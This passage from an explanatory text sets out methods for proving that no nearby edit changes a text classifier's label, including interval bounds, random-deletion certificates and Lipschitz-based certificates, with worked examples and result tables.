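Fluency is now the easiest requirement to meet, at least when a capable model writes whole phrases. Checking whether the label has changed takes one more query to the classifier. If the classifier is itself a language model, that query should go in a new conversation, because an earlier answer left in the context may influence the new label.

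Checking that an edit is close to the original takes more work. Ross and colleagues concede that MiCE's edits may contain unnecessary changes, and they suggest a stricter standard, that no smaller subset of the changes may produce the desired label. For the edit that replaced "dull", "predictable" and "failed", a program would have to test six partial versions, three with one change and three with two. With k changes there are 2^k − 2 partial versions, or 1,022 for ten changes. Restoring one original word at a time takes fewer tests and finds any change that is unnecessary by itself.

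An edit can pass the full test without being the closest counterfactual, because changing a different word might be enough to flip the label. Ruling that out means accounting for every text closer to the original, including those the language model never proposed.

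## Proving that no nearby text changes the answer

A search that finds no counterfactual doesn't prove that none exists, because it may have missed one. In Wang and Wang's tests on film reviews, the PWWS attack cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 87.6% to 13.5%. With their defence, which replaces words with random synonyms, accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 81.2%. The defence may have removed most of the adversarial examples, or it may have made them harder for PWWS to find, since replacing words every time the classifier runs makes the search's feedback noisy.

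A certificate is a proof that no text within a stated distance of the input changes the label. If it covers all texts within two edits, the closest counterfactual is at least three edits away, so a search that finds one at three edits has found one as close as possible. Most certification methods are sound but not complete, meaning they never certify a distance within which some text changes the label, but may fail to certify a distance even when no such text exists. A failure therefore doesn't show that there is a counterfactual within that distance.

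A proof needs an exact definition of "nearby". Despite their faults, edit distance and substitution tables can provide one, such as "every text within two word edits" or "every text in which each word is kept or replaced by one of its candidates". "Every text with the same meaning" is too vague. Even with a substitution table, it can be hard to determine which texts an attack can reach, because in some attacks, such as the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, one replacement can affect which others the rules allow. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, solved this by deriving every candidate set from the original text.

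### Enclosing the permitted words in a box

The median film review in Jia and colleagues' test had 10^31 permitted versions, too many to check one by one. Giving interchangeable words the same embedding would stop swaps from affecting the classifier, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings. If "good" can be swapped for a second word, and that word for a third, all three must share an embedding. The researchers found that such chains would merge 19,122 of 50,000 words into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

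They used interval bound propagation instead. For each coordinate j, the method finds the lowest value ℓ_j and the highest value u_j among the embeddings of the word and its candidates. These limits form a box that contains all the permitted embeddings.

Suppose "good" is at (1, 0), and its candidate replacements are "fine" at (0.9, 0.3) and "decent" at (0.8, −0.1). The smallest box containing all three runs from 0.8 to 1 in the first coordinate and from −0.1 to 0.3 in the second. If a classifier labels the text positive whenever the first coordinate minus the second exceeds 0.4, no substitution can change the label, because the lowest value in the box is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the threshold is 0.55, the proof fails at that corner of the box, even though no word lies there and the lowest-scoring word, "fine", scores 0.6.

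In a neural network, each layer turns the limits on its inputs into limits on its outputs. For a unit that computes a·x + b, the lowest output is

Σ a_j ℓ_j (over positive a_j) + Σ a_j u_j (over negative a_j) + b

and swapping ℓ and u gives the highest. Jia and colleagues derived similar rules for the multiplications and softmax functions in recurrent networks and attention layers. If the lowest possible score of the predicted label is still above the highest possible score of every other label, no combination of permitted words can change the prediction.

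The limits become looser from layer to layer, because the method assumes that all of a layer's inputs can take their worst values at once. On ordinary classifiers the proof almost always fails. Jia and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to minimise

(1 − κ) · loss + κ · (upper limit on the loss)

where κ (kappa) sets the weight of the worst case. The table gives their results for a convolutional network, which combines each word with its neighbours, on 1,000 film reviews.

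| Training | Correct after a genetic attack | Provably correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered copies of the texts | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With the upper limit on the loss | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true share of reviews that no permitted substitution can flip lies between the two figures in each row. In the second row it could be almost anything up to 35.2%, while in the third it is known to within a percentage point. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours. The special training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

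*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same idea to character replacements as well as synonyms. Progress on film reviews was slow at first, but *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports a certified accuracy of 76.45%. It also states that interval bounds are useless for BERT because they grow exponentially with the number of layers.

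A newer method bounds how strongly the output reacts to its input and how quickly that reaction changes. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, show that when the embeddings change by δ, output i changes by at most

Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|

where M contains limits on the first derivatives and T limits on the second. Training keeps both small. They report a certified accuracy of 90.7% on questions from Yahoo. This is hard to compare with other results, since Wang and Wang's ordinary classifiers labelled only 71 to 73% of unaltered Yahoo texts correctly, so the two groups probably set up the task differently. The method covers recurrent and convolutional networks, but not transformers, the type of network behind BERT and current language models.

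### Deleting words at random

Interval bounds work poorly for edit distance. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) explain in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that these bounds assume an input of fixed length, which rules out insertions and deletions. Also, if any character may replace any other at any position, the boxes contain every text of that length.

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from malware detection. It makes many copies of a text, deletes each word of each copy with probability p, and runs the classifier on what remains. The final prediction is the label most copies receive.

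Let q be the majority label's share of the copies, and suppose someone replaces r words. Apply the same random deletions to the original and the edited text. With probability p^r, they remove all r of the replaced words, which leaves two identical texts with the same label. The edits can therefore lower the majority label's share by at most 1 − p^r. An inserted or deleted word appears in only one of the texts, and removing it also makes the rest match, so the same limit applies to all three kinds of edit. The label keeps at least half of the copies if

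q − (1 − p^r) ≥ 1/2, which means p^r ≥ 3/2 − q

The certified radius is the largest whole number r that satisfies this condition. For p = 0.9 and q = 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.55. Since 0.9^5 is 0.590 and 0.9^6 is 0.531, the radius is 5. With more than two labels, the runner-up may have less than the remaining 1 − q, in which case the full formula in *CERT-ED* gives a larger radius.

There are too many possible deletions to try them all, so Huang and colleagues choose the label from 1,000 copies with random deletions and estimate its share from another 4,000. They use a cautious lower estimate for q, and the certificate holds with at least 95% probability, whereas certificates from interval bounds are deterministic.

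Even if every copy receives the same label, p^r must be at least 1/2, so the radius can't exceed 3 for p = 0.8, 6 for p = 0.9 or 13 for p = 0.95. Raising p allows a larger radius but leaves the classifier fewer words. At p = 0.9, about 23 words of an average film review remain, and the seven-word film phrase disappears completely from 48% of copies.

The table shows results for the classifier RoBERTa, with the best of three deletion rates for each collection.

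| Collection | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without deletion | Accuracy with deletion | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

Film reviews and spam messages are about the same length, but the median radius for spam is three times as large and reaches the maximum for p = 0.9. The evidence of spam is probably spread over many words, while the verdict of a review may depend on one or two.

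Long texts can lose a larger share of their words than short ones and still be recognisable, so a fixed deletion rate is inefficient for them. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate with length so that roughly the same number of words remains. If the rate is 90% for a 230-word text, it is about 95% for a 460-word text. The proof is more complicated because an insertion now also changes the deletion rate. The paper's methods increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average.

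### Limiting the effect of a single edit

LipsLev, a method from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, gives a proof without random sampling and needs only one run of the classifier. It counts edits in characters instead of words.

Let the margin g(x) be the score of the predicted label minus the score of another label. LipsLev computes a number G, called a Lipschitz constant, such that

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ G · d(x, x′)

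for any two texts, where d is their edit distance. Each edit can then lower the margin by at most G, so the certified radius is g(x)/G, rounded down. With a margin of 2.3 and G = 1, the radius is 2. If there are more than two labels, the smallest of the resulting radii counts.

G is the product of one constant for each layer. Ordinary edit distance works only for the characters, and later layers contain sequences of real-valued vectors, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues use a generalised edit distance. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the distance, and replacing one vector with another adds the length of their difference. The constant for the embedding layer is the largest generalised distance that a single character edit can cause. A convolutional layer has a larger constant if its weights are large or if each input vector affects many outputs.

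Ordinary training makes G far too large. For one classifier of film-review sentences, G was 129, and LipsLev could not certify any sentences. Dividing each layer by its own constant during training keeps G at or below 1. This raised certified accuracy to 7% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 87% to 67%.

On AG-News, the best version labelled 74.80% of unaltered items correctly. The next table shows how many were still correct after the Charmer attack and how many each kind of proof could verify.

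| Method | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 62.20% | 46.47% | 7.3 |
| Trying every text | 62.07% | too slow | 29 |
| Interval bounds, adapted to edits | 29.10% | not possible | 32 |
| LipsLev | 38.80% | 13.93% | 0.01 |

At distance 1 there are at most 85,686 texts to try for each item, so the true answer is known. Charmer missed a label change in only about one item in a thousand, so when it finds none, that is strong evidence that no text at this distance changes the label. LipsLev proved the label safe for about three fifths of the items where it was safe. At distance 2 there can be billions of texts, and the true figure could lie between 13.93% and 46.47%.

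CERT-ED, which uses random deletion, does better on the same collection. A single character edit changes at most two words, for example when it removes the space between them, so CERT-ED's median radius of two words covers every such edit for at least half of the news items. Its classifier is also much more accurate. However, the method needs thousands of runs per text, and there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong.

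### Certificates for larger models

LipsLev doesn't cover transformers. Transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant unless they are modified, and changing a character can change how a word is split into tokens. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on this family of methods, describes LipsLev as a first step towards using the methods for language.

*WARP* (2026) corrects a transformer's errors by adjusting an inner layer, then gives a certificate for the corrected model. But the certified radius is a distance between vectors inside the network, so converting it to a number of word edits would require knowing how far a single edit can move those vectors.

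Random deletion works with any classifier, but running a large model 5,000 times per text takes a lot of compute. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) use the many-run certificate only to calibrate a faster test. This test runs the classifier once, on a randomly altered copy of the text, and approves the text if the classifier's confidence is above a threshold. They set the threshold on a sample of texts so that the test rarely approves a text that the many-run certificate would reject.

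They tested this on AG-News with RoBERTa. The table gives the share of items that were both correctly labelled and certified.

| Edits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-ED | 84.7% | 75.2% | 60.3% | 38.2% | 14.5% |
| Cheap test | 66.3% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 10.3% | 4.5% |

The test that uses less compute gives a weaker guarantee. It covers only insertions, and on average, at most 5% of future texts will pass it even though an edit has changed their label. This may be good enough for monitoring a large service, but it doesn't prove anything about a particular text. RoBERTa is also small by the standards of 2026, and the larger models in the study classify images.

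*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certifies large language models against word replacements. A language model first selects the most important words of a text. The method then makes many versions by randomly replacing some of these words with synonyms, discards versions whose meaning seems to have drifted, and takes a majority vote over the rest. The certified radius applies to the selected words. An edit to the full text could change which words are selected, so the radius doesn't directly show how many edits to that text are safe. The radius also depends on a factor for how stable the synonym replacement is. A lower value gives a larger radius, and the proof holds only if the value is justified.

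### Small radii and wrong labels

A certified radius of two words is small for a film review of 231 words. If a search finds a counterfactual nine edits away, the closest one could still be three to nine edits away. Attackers can also make more edits than the certificate covers. In the CERT-ED experiments on news items, TextFooler lowered the accuracy of the classifier protected by random deletions from 92.0% to 56.1%, and that of the unprotected classifier to 22.1%.

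A larger radius isn't always better, because texts within it may deserve a different label. A certificate for one-word edits to "a good film with a slow start" would prove that the classifier also labels "a bad film with a slow start" positive, which is the wrong label.

Training for large radii can favour a classifier that ignores the text. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues penalised a large G heavily, one classifier of film-review sentences reached a certified accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 7% for their usual method. But its ordinary accuracy was only 56.2%, and giving every sentence the same label would also have scored 55.7%.

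Many texts with the same meaning lie outside the radius. For example, "Photography and directing were on point" is five word edits away from "Also great directing and photography", which is well beyond the median radius for film reviews. No substitution table could turn one into the other.

These methods also rarely certify the classifier being explained. Interval bounds and LipsLev proved almost nothing about ordinarily trained classifiers, and CERT-ED certifies the majority vote over shortened texts, which may differ from the classifier's answer to the full text. To prove that an applicant's letter was at least three words away from a different decision, a bank would have to make its decisions with a certifiable classifier.
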